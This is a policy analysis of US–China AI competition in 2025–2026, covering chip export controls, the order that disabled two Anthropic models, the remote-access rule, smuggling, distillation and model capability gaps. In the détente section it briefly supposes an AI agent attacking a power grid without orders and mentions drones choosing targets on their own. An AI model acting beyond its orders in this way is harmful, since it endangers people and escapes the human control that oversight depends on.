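An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test samples from every shipment. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so the testing rule meant they had to pass through American territory on the way to China. This helped the government collect its share as a tariff on imports, since the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. The tests confirmed a chip's capabilities but did not show how the buyer used it. Washington relied mainly on Chinese buyers to screen their own customers, rather than sending inspectors as CoCom's members had in the 1970s.

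The Federal Register notice describes the conditions as a way to ensure that China's advanced computing does not exceed American capabilities or supply. This aim is much more modest than Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible". It was defensive when judged by what would satisfy the state pursuing it, because a two-to-one American advantage in the chips concerned would have been enough.

### Dependence or denial

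Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was the best-known advocate of selling AI chips to China. In May 2025 he called the export controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own software, and switching to another company's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Each Chinese developer who stays with Nvidia is one fewer customer for Huawei, which needs customers to pay for better chips and to find faults in its software. Continued sales would also give Nvidia money for research, and Washington could threaten to cut off the supply in a crisis.

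Those who favour denial reply that the buyer gets most of a chip's strategic value soon after delivery, while the seller's leverage depends on future events and may never materialise. A Chinese laboratory that trains a model on American chips still has the model if the United States later stops selling them. It can also move the model to Chinese chips, since running a finished model on different chips usually requires rewriting much less code than training one does.

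Timing matters greatly in this dispute. Suppose that Chinese firms make chips worth 100 units of computing this year. If the United States refuses to sell chips to China, these firms have the whole Chinese market and double their output each year. If it sells China 150 units a year, competition limits their annual growth to 50 per cent.

| Year | Added under denial | Total under denial | Added with sales | Total with sales |
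| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 250 | 250 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 550 |
| 3 | 400 | 700 | 375 | 925 |
| 4 | 800 | 1,500 | 488 | 1,413 |

With these invented figures, sales give China more computing for three years than it would have without them, and less from the fourth. Someone who expects a decisive period within three years should oppose the sales, while someone who expects decades of rivalry might support them. American leverage also shrinks, because American chips make up 60 per cent of China's new computing in the first year but only 31 per cent in the fourth. A cut-off would hurt China less each year unless sales kept growing.

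The case for selling fails if sales do not slow China's own chip industry. Chinese output would then still double each year, and by the fourth year China would have 2,100 units instead of 1,500. The Chinese government can cause this by telling companies how many foreign chips they may buy. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that there had been "a paucity of orders" for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026). He added that Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind.

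The weak demand is evidence against the dependence strategy, which needs willing buyers. However, demand may have been weak partly because Chinese companies that could rent newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia, or buy smuggled ones, had less reason to apply for an H200. If so, orders could rise now that the rules on renting are stricter.

Washington's reversals also weakened the case for selling. A supplier gains influence when customers trust it enough to stop looking for alternatives. After April 2025, Chinese companies could not safely assume that American chips would still be available in a year, even if a licence had been granted. Consistent sales might have made China somewhat dependent on American chips, while consistent denial would at least have prevented licensed sales. Alternating between the two policies supplied China with some chips and gave it a strong reason to replace them.

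### The order that shut down two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the government applied denial to AI models themselves. On 12 June, Anthropic announced that it was disabling its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after receiving an order to keep them from foreign nationals. The company said the order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The government had not disclosed the order itself when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders had to infer its legal basis from Anthropic's description.

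The order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. It did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans, but Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. An online service generally has a customer's email address and payment details but no record of their citizenship. Amazon's cloud business withdrew the models in all regions at Anthropic's request. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

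Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and warned that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments" (quoted in The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), eighteen days after the shutdown began.

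*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the June order as a reversal of policy. A year earlier, the administration had refused to enforce the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters, and had promised to spread American AI around the world. The order went further than that control in one respect, because it restricted who could use the models at all, whereas the control would have restricted who could receive a copy of the parameters.

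The order was also poorly targeted against China. Anthropic did not offer its models there, so the customers who lost access were mostly Americans and people in friendly countries. The order had no exemption for allies, and Australian, German and Japanese engineers all counted as foreign nationals. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted an expert who said the decision would "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reported doubts about how the United States would police the most powerful systems.

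The concern behind the order was reasonable, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands. A government could address it by asking the developer to delay a release or to verify who uses particular functions. Restricting access by citizenship is a poor substitute, because it excludes most of the people who would use the model to repair software and does not stop American criminals.

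### Remote access and the Nvidia affair

Until late 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent computers in Malaysia that it could not have imported into China. Commerce restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has four main parts:

- Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if the centre will provide significant computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
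- Exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand need a licence, except for buyers with American headquarters or parent companies.
- Foreign chip factories have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip they make for an outside designer is not a restricted AI chip.
- The Diffusion Rule formally ends.

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means a total processing score of more than 12 million at one data centre or a group of linked ones. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need about eight months to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but not the training of a frontier model. Systems that recommend videos or products are exempt.

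The rule regulates the sale or transfer of chips according to who will use them, but not the act of logging in to a foreign computer. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have ninety days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and otherwise "face future export restrictions". The threat works because AI data centres regularly need new chips, so it is weaker against an operator that plans to run its present machines until they wear out. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier deployments open to challenge.

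The stated purpose had changed since January, when the H200 rule was meant to keep China from exceeding American computing power. The November rule was meant to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, which is closer to setting a rival back than to preserving a balance. Together, the two rules still let Chinese companies obtain the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, under licence, but closed most routes to anything better. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), one route remains, because Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

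The rule came days after a scandal at Nvidia. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November amid scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed, a Singapore company. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed rents computing in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. There were also allegations that Huang had had an affair with a Chinese spy. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that Beijing denied the woman was a spy.

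Nvidia soon reinstated Huang. On 1 December he spoke to House committees behind closed doors for twelve hours and said he did not believe the woman was a spy (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026). Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, called Huang's alleged actions "borderline espionage". *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a New York Times finding of a dozen ties between the Trump family and Nvidia.

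This damaged the most influential advocate of selling chips to China, though it does not show whether the sales are wise. It also drew attention to a weak point in the case for sales. A government that licenses some chips and forbids others has to know where both kinds go, and the suspicions about Megaspeed suggest that the US government often did not know.

The affair also exposed disagreement within the administration. The Commerce Department enforces export controls, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule. Bessent had voiced disagreements with Lutnick over chip restrictions but later played down those disagreements.

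Members of Congress want to put some of these controls into law, where a president could not reverse them so easily. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced in 2025. It would extend export law to remote access, covering cases that a rule about chips can miss. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking tools. Both bills lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless the two chambers pass them first. Congress could pass them as part of the annual defence policy bill. In late October, White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on export control measures for annual policy legislation, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

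### What third countries can choose

The simplest course for a country without its own AI industry is to accept American chips and models on American terms. The November rule makes this easiest when an American company owns the chips. An American cloud company can still bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence if it meets the reporting requirements, but a Malaysian company building its own data centre needs a licence. A government that wants compute quickly therefore has a reason to let an American company own it, although the government then has less control over it.

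Several countries had benefited from serving both sides. Singapore and Malaysia, for example, host data centres with American chips and Chinese tenants. After the rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for some projects on hold, according to Nanos and colleagues. Operators with Chinese tenants tried to sell their chips. These reactions went further than the rule, which requires licences but does not ban sales.

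Washington has also threatened governments directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and penalties could include import restrictions and tighter licensing for the whole country. Singapore is reviewing the measures, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). It was included in the list of five even though it had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, in December 2025.

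A country could choose Chinese technology instead. Buyers outside China take a legal risk if they use Huawei's AI chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using the chips could break American export rules, because Huawei probably made them with American technology. Chinese models are easier to adopt because many are open-weight, so a government can run one without asking for permission. The June shutdown made this advantage much more visible, because a foreign ministry or hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight through no fault of its own.

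Richer countries can build some capacity of their own, or at least keep a second supplier ready. Almost none can become completely independent, because so few firms make the chips. But a country that can move its most important services to another model within a few days has much less to fear from a letter like the one Anthropic received. Each demonstration that Washington can switch the technology off gives other countries a reason to avoid depending on it, which should worry American officials who want the world to depend on American AI. CoCom's members learned something similar about their alliance when President Reagan extended sanctions to European firms.

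### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit, a three-day state visit, they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, with the dialogue's next meeting due by November. The White House said both governments would use the term "super intelligence", so the dialogue can cover any kind of AI despite its name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

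The governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications. A new Board of Trade began operating that week, with proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of non-strategic imports from each country. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI. This principle is much broader than the two countries' 2024 agreement, under President Biden, that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but it is also less precise. Bessent first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A general could order an attack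 and leave a swarm of drones to select every target without violating the second version, but this would violate the first.

Chip controls stayed largely separate from these talks. The November rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xi, speaking in Shenzhen the day before, had called for more cooperation on AI, while US officials told reporters that Trump did not plan to raise the Nvidia affair.

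### How far this resembles détente

Supporters of the talks can point to similarities with the Cold War. The two leaders are trying to agree on rules while the rivalry continues, they treat each other as equals in public, and trade again gives both governments something to lose. A channel that does little in ordinary times could matter a great deal if an AI agent attacked another country's power grid without orders, because the victim would have to decide within hours whether the attack was deliberate.

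The closest precedent, though, predates détente. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link but kept building missiles. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that risked a nuclear detonation, and in 1972 they limited missile launchers and missile defences and set rules for encounters between their warships at sea. The AI talks have so far reached roughly the first of these stages. They have produced a communication channel, a dialogue and a principle about human involvement, but no duty to report particular incidents and no limits on chips, data centres or models.

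Sceptics have a stronger objection than slow progress, which is that neither side can verify the other's compliance with the Shenzhen principle. The missile agreements lasted because each side could count the other's launchers from satellites, but satellites cannot show whether a person approved a drone's target. A government that suspected cheating could not check, and might prepare its own autonomous weapons as a precaution. The principle therefore gives neither side much reason to be less wary, though it may still influence how the two armed forces train their officers.

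Kissinger also tied trade and recognition to Soviet restraint, whereas the Trump administration has kept chip controls and AI talks separate. This is sensible because the incident channel needs to stay open during disputes over chips. But it also means that China gets nothing in AI policy for restraint, and the United States cannot use its chip controls to obtain better inspections or a duty to report incidents. A government that wanted a bargain would have to say which controls it would relax and what it wanted in return.

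The political scientist Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, proposes a middle course in *Autocrats vs. Democrats* (2025). He would keep what worked in the Cold War, such as alliances and military deterrence, and avoid its mistakes, including exaggerated fears of the rival and a readiness to fight everywhere. He would restrict economic ties that endanger American security but not cut China off. For AI, this would suggest consistently denying China the best chips, trading normally in most other goods, and continuing to talk about accidents even during disputes.

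American policy in late 2026 contains all three of those elements, and Bessent described its economic side in similar terms when he said the United States wanted to "de-risk" from China without decoupling. But the policy lacks steadiness. The best chip that could legally be sold to China changed three times in 2025 and early 2026, and neither Chinese buyers nor allied governments can tell which restrictions are permanent and which are negotiable. The tariff cuts and the trade truce are still unsettled, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

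## China's response and its distance from the frontier, 2018–2026

Chinese policy on AI has been steadier than American policy. Since April 2018, when an American order halted ZTE within weeks, Chinese leaders have tried to make China less dependent on technology that Washington can withhold, and other countries more dependent on China. The results are hard to judge. Huawei's chip business is growing quickly, the best Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, and Chinese companies still work hard to get Nvidia chips. Supporters and critics of American export controls both cite these facts.

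### The charge of containment

In May 2018 Xi Jinping told China's leading scientists that the country could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. In March 2023, five months after the first broad chip controls, he accused Western countries led by the United States of "containment, encirclement and suppression". Chinese officials use the word containment for almost any attempt to hold back China's development. This usage is broader than Kennan's and leaves out his hope that the rival would change.

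State media now apply the charge to most US policy on Chinese technology. In *How the US uses chip curbs, investment screening, entity listings*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Hu and Liu (2026) list chip rules, sanctions, and an October order to remove DeepSeek's products from government computers. They also object to a US security advisory of 8 September 2026, which accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale but accepted that distillation is a legitimate and common technique. In their view, Republicans and Democrats differ over tactics but both want to limit China's progress.

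The charge is fair for the chip rules, from Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead to the November 2026 rule on remote access. It is much weaker for the DeepSeek order, which protects American networks and takes nothing from China. Chinese officials tend to describe their own aim as only development, although the State Council's 2017 plan was to overtake every other country by 2030.

### Self-reliance and the AI Plus programme

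At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi acknowledged that China was short of basic theory and core technologies for AI, and told officials to "face up to the gap". Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), quotes him in testimony to the US Senate, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

China has responded by trying to build every stage of chip production at home. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that the government is putting well over $150 billion into semiconductors between 2014 and 2030. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, thinks China might achieve this in packaging and older types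 of chip, but not in the advanced chips that train AI.

In November 2026 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, called self-sufficiency in core chips irreversible. According to the Chinese technology news report *华为中国份额反超英伟达* (快科技, 2026), he said an industrial country of 1.4 billion people would never let others decide whether it could get essential products. He admitted that Chinese chips were not yet as good as everyone had hoped, but said companies no longer had to worry every day about losing their supply.

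The aim Xu describes is defensive, since a secure supply would satisfy it. Xi added a second aim in a 2020 speech, calling for international supply chains to depend more tightly on China so that foreigners would not dare to cut it off. Chinese officials call the combination "dual circulation". Chhabra describes it as a plan to free China from dependence on foreign inputs while the world depends on Chinese outputs. His employer wants tighter controls, so he has reason to stress the threat, but Xi's speech supports him. Dependence that deters an embargo can also help China compel other concessions, and it would shift power towards China even if its leaders only wanted protection.

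The AI Plus programme focuses more on using AI than on inventing it. In August 2025 the State Council called for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It wanted AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The percentages are hard to interpret, but the emphasis on adoption matches Jeffrey Ding's theory that great powers gain most by spreading a technology widely. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026.

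AI Plus doesn't interfere with anyone else's AI, so it is hard to call it offensive in itself. It also suits a country short of chips, because a government that cannot train the best model can still try to get more use out of the second-best one.

### Open-weight models

Most leading Chinese laboratories publish the weights of their models. This was originally a commercial choice, though the AI Plus document also supports open-source development. A company without enough chips to serve millions of foreign customers can still win users, because those users run the model on their own computers. *中美大模型2026年差距判断*, a June 2026 analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that Chinese open models had made up about 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, over the previous year.

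Open-weight models threaten the revenue of the leading American laboratories. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a widespread fear that good, cheap open models would turn AI models into a commodity and destroy those laboratories' profit margins. The laboratories spend much of their revenue on chips and research, so lower margins could also reduce the American lead. Beijing need not have planned this, and the policy of releasing models openly may not last. Some companies already keep their strongest models private, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025.

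### Rare earths as leverage

China's best countermeasure is its control of minerals. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for seven rare earths in April 2025. In October 2025 it announced a much broader rule that closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. Companies anywhere would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value, and officials would have reviewed uses in advanced chips and military AI case by case.

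China announced the rule ten days after the Commerce Department extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, each government agreed to suspend its new rule for a year. This was compellence, and it worked quickly. China's demand was limited, the harm was about to begin, and China stopped once the demand was met.

China's aim in this episode was defensive, to restore the rules of a few weeks earlier. Chinese leaders also learned that they could get an American export control removed. China's leverage will shrink as other countries open mines and refineries, just as American leverage over chips shrinks when Chinese factories improve. For now, each government can seriously harm the other, which is one reason they kept negotiating in 2026.

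### Proposals for world AI governance

Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It opposed using technological advantages to block other countries and said that all countries had an equal right to develop AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become limited to a few countries and companies.

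These proposals would change who makes the rules. Amodei's coalition would deny chips to adversaries, which China's version of the rules would prohibit. Developing countries have good reasons to like this prohibition, since most of them were in the limited tier of the AI Diffusion Rule. But the proposals include little about inspection or limits on China's own laboratories, and are meant more to weaken a restriction on China than to restrain AI.

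### Huawei's output against Nvidia's

The gap between China and the frontier is largest in chips. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls at the National Security Council, measures this gap the usual way, by multiplying the number of chips a company makes by the performance of each. A company can make up for weaker chips by joining many of them together, as Huawei does in its "supernodes", but only if it has enough chips.

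McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations very generously assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output still falls as a share of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips improve faster. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI put Huawei's total at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Hudson Institute quotes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that compares Huawei with all American producers. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* uses a reported figure of 750,000 for Huawei's newest chips.

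| Estimate | Period | Huawei's computing output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2025, 2026, 2027 | 5, 4 and 2 per cent of Nvidia's |
| Somala and Bye | 2026 | About 4 per cent of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 1–2 per cent of American production |
| Perry World House | 2026 | Under 1 per cent of American competitors' |

These estimates draw on some of the same roadmaps and reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also mostly leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon. Even if those designers doubled the Chinese total, that total would still be less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

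High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and will get 9 times as much computing from each gigabyte. On those figures, Huawei would produce about 1 per cent of Nvidia's computing if it used only Chinese-made memory, and about 11 per cent if it also smuggled in ten times its domestic supply.

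Huawei's history is some of the best evidence that controls have slowed China. According to McGuire, Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip in 2019, and TSMC made it. Huawei still had good designers after it lost access to TSMC in 2020, but it made no AI chips until 2024, and the one it then produced was substantially worse.

Chinese manufacturers are improving. The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) that Huawei planned to sell its Ascend 960 chip from 2027, was developing its own memory, and was interested in markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Two months later, Huawei's Xu said the company could not meet demand even in China, so it would supply only small numbers abroad. Some American officials justify chip exports by warning that Huawei would otherwise fill the gap, but this shortage means that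 danger is still some years off.

### Shares of the world's compute

McGuire puts the American share of the world's compute at well over half, a more cautious estimate than Segal's, which gives the United States 75 per cent and China 15 per cent. Researchers can count only the clusters they find out about, and Chinese companies have good reason to hide theirs. The figures are also based on where computers are, not who uses them, so a data centre in Malaysia that trains a model for ByteDance does not count towards China's share.

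Electricity may matter more in future. By Chhabra's figures, China added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. It therefore has enough power to run many inefficient chips, and cheap electricity would become an advantage if Chinese factories could make enough of those chips.

### How many months behind

The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. A steady average means that Chinese laboratories were advancing about as fast as American ones, with far fewer chips.

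The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI used a method from exam scoring that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times DeepSeek's. On a task that GPT-5.5 had a 90 per cent chance of solving, DeepSeek's model would have had about a 42 per cent chance.

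DeepSeek's own choice of tests implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and some were private, so developers could not have trained on those questions. CAISI's result is probably the better guide to how the model handles unfamiliar work. But it covers only one model, and better ones soon followed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat the best American models in one coding comparison, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

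Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the newest figure, counting the days since an American company first sold a model that scored as well as the Chinese one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows every day until a better Chinese model appears. Several other measures compare open-weight models with closed ones. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so these measures roughly compare China with America. The Decoder reports the British government's estimate, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) bases its own on the length of the tasks each model can complete, measured by the time a person would need.

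| Measure | Compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Open and closed models | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 in early 2025 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models | 4.4 months |
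| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and American models | 3 months |

China's lag in months seems to have shrunk in 2026, but the gap in capability may not have. In Epoch's data for December 2025, the best American model was about 9 points ahead of the best Chinese one. OpenAI's o3 had passed the Chinese model's score eight months earlier. In 2026 closed models led open ones by an average of 8 points, equivalent to four months of progress. With margins of error of about 3 points, the two gaps are indistinguishable. American laboratories covered the distance in half the time, which fits Amodei's remark that progress had sped up drastically.

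Newspapers often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI report, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports about 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor measure of the gap because scores bunch together as models approach full marks on a test. For example, a model that scores 96 per cent makes twice as many mistakes as one that scores 98 per cent, although their scores differ by only two points.

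The gap also varies with the task. Huxiu judges that Chinese developers have caught up in Chinese-language conversation and small models and almost caught up in reading documents, but need another year or two on long programming tasks that an agent has to finish alone. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of hacking ability, found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. Strategists worry most about this kind of work, so an average over all tests probably understates the lead that matters to them.

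All these measures use publicly released models. If an American laboratory had built a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro four months before releasing one, the true lag on 3 December would have been seven months, unless Moonshot had also delayed releasing its model.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

Heads of Chinese laboratories have fairly consistently described a shortage of computing power as their main problem. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company had never been short of money and that the problem was the ban on advanced chips. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years. He explained that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, whereas American laboratories could devote vast amounts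 to research.

Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge", and who did not expect imports to slow China's push for self-sufficiency. Anthropic also says that the main Chinese voices calling the controls futile are officials and state media. By late 2026, that description was too simple, because state media also carried less confident assessments. In Tao's article for the state-run Global Times, the telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang said that the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters were so expensive.

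Complaining of a chip shortage could win these Chinese executives subsidies, import permits or sympathy for a weak product. But their complaints are consistent with the production figures and with their companies' spending on smuggled and rented chips.

### Smuggled chips

Nanos and colleagues, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips. Huawei will reportedly make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, and each is weaker than Nvidia's H100 of 2022. Smugglers may therefore have given China more computing power than Huawei will add in 2026. Earlier estimates of smuggling were much lower, with researchers at CNAS putting the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at 10,000 to several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate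 of 140,000.

The public part of SemiAnalysis's evidence is that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting to China. The figures can differ because Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's statistics and an import from Taiwan in China's.

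Most of these shipments could in principle be ordinary servers, which are legal and fall under the same customs code. To check, SemiAnalysis divides the value of shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units. The average is $350,000–450,000, far too much for an ordinary server, and it jumped in 2026. SemiAnalysis concludes that at least $11 billion worth of AI servers reached China this way in 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Huawei expects a similar amount, $12 billion, from AI processors in 2026.

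The method provides good evidence that large numbers of AI servers reach China through third countries, but it doesn't establish the 1.5 gigawatt figure. $11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each. If each server holds eight chips, the total is 220,000 chips, which draw about a third of a gigawatt. The rest of the estimate has to come from earlier years and from private data that SemiAnalysis sells. The firm believes that re-exports from the United States are the largest source. Customs codes also can't distinguish a smuggled server from a licensed one, although Bessent's remark about a lack of orders suggests that few H200s arrived legally.

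Court cases and testimony confirm parts of this account. The Cipher Brief reported that a company called "Luxuriate Your Life" bought $390 million worth of servers and sent them through Malaysia. Huawei used shell companies to get TSMC to make about two million chiplets, the pieces of silicon that go into its Ascend processors. Each processor uses two, so this was enough for about a million processors, five times as many as the Commerce Department thought Huawei could make in 2025. A single deception can therefore matter more than years of smuggling in small lots, as CoCom also found with the Toshiba machines.

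### Rented computing

SemiAnalysis's count excludes rented chips, and there is no good public estimate of their number. According to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia. In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, McGuire said that DeepSeek could legally have trained a whole model on Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, who had once supported the controls, replied that such a loophole might be bigger than the part of the policy that worked.

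McGuire answered that renting at least keeps the chips within reach of American law. A government can cut off a renter's access, which is an advantage in a crisis because it cannot take back smuggled chips. But this works only if the cloud company knows who the renter is, and it does not affect a model the renter has already trained and downloaded.

### Distillation

American laboratories estimate the extent of distillation by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It linked the accounts to the laboratories partly through IP addresses and other technical traces, which outsiders cannot check. The count also excludes any accounts that escaped detection.

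Nobody has shown how many months distillation saves. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2 per cent of the 15 trillion that might be used in a large model's main training. Distilled text could not replace that training, but it could help a great deal in the later stages, when developers use much smaller amounts of carefully chosen material to teach a model to reason and use tools. A laboratory that uses distillation still needs its own chips and engineers.

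Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at other things, which fits this account. The White House's science adviser had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A follower cannot easily copy answers that the original model refuses to give. The pattern isn't proof, since Moonshot may just have worked less on hacking.

### Did the controls slow China or make it independent?

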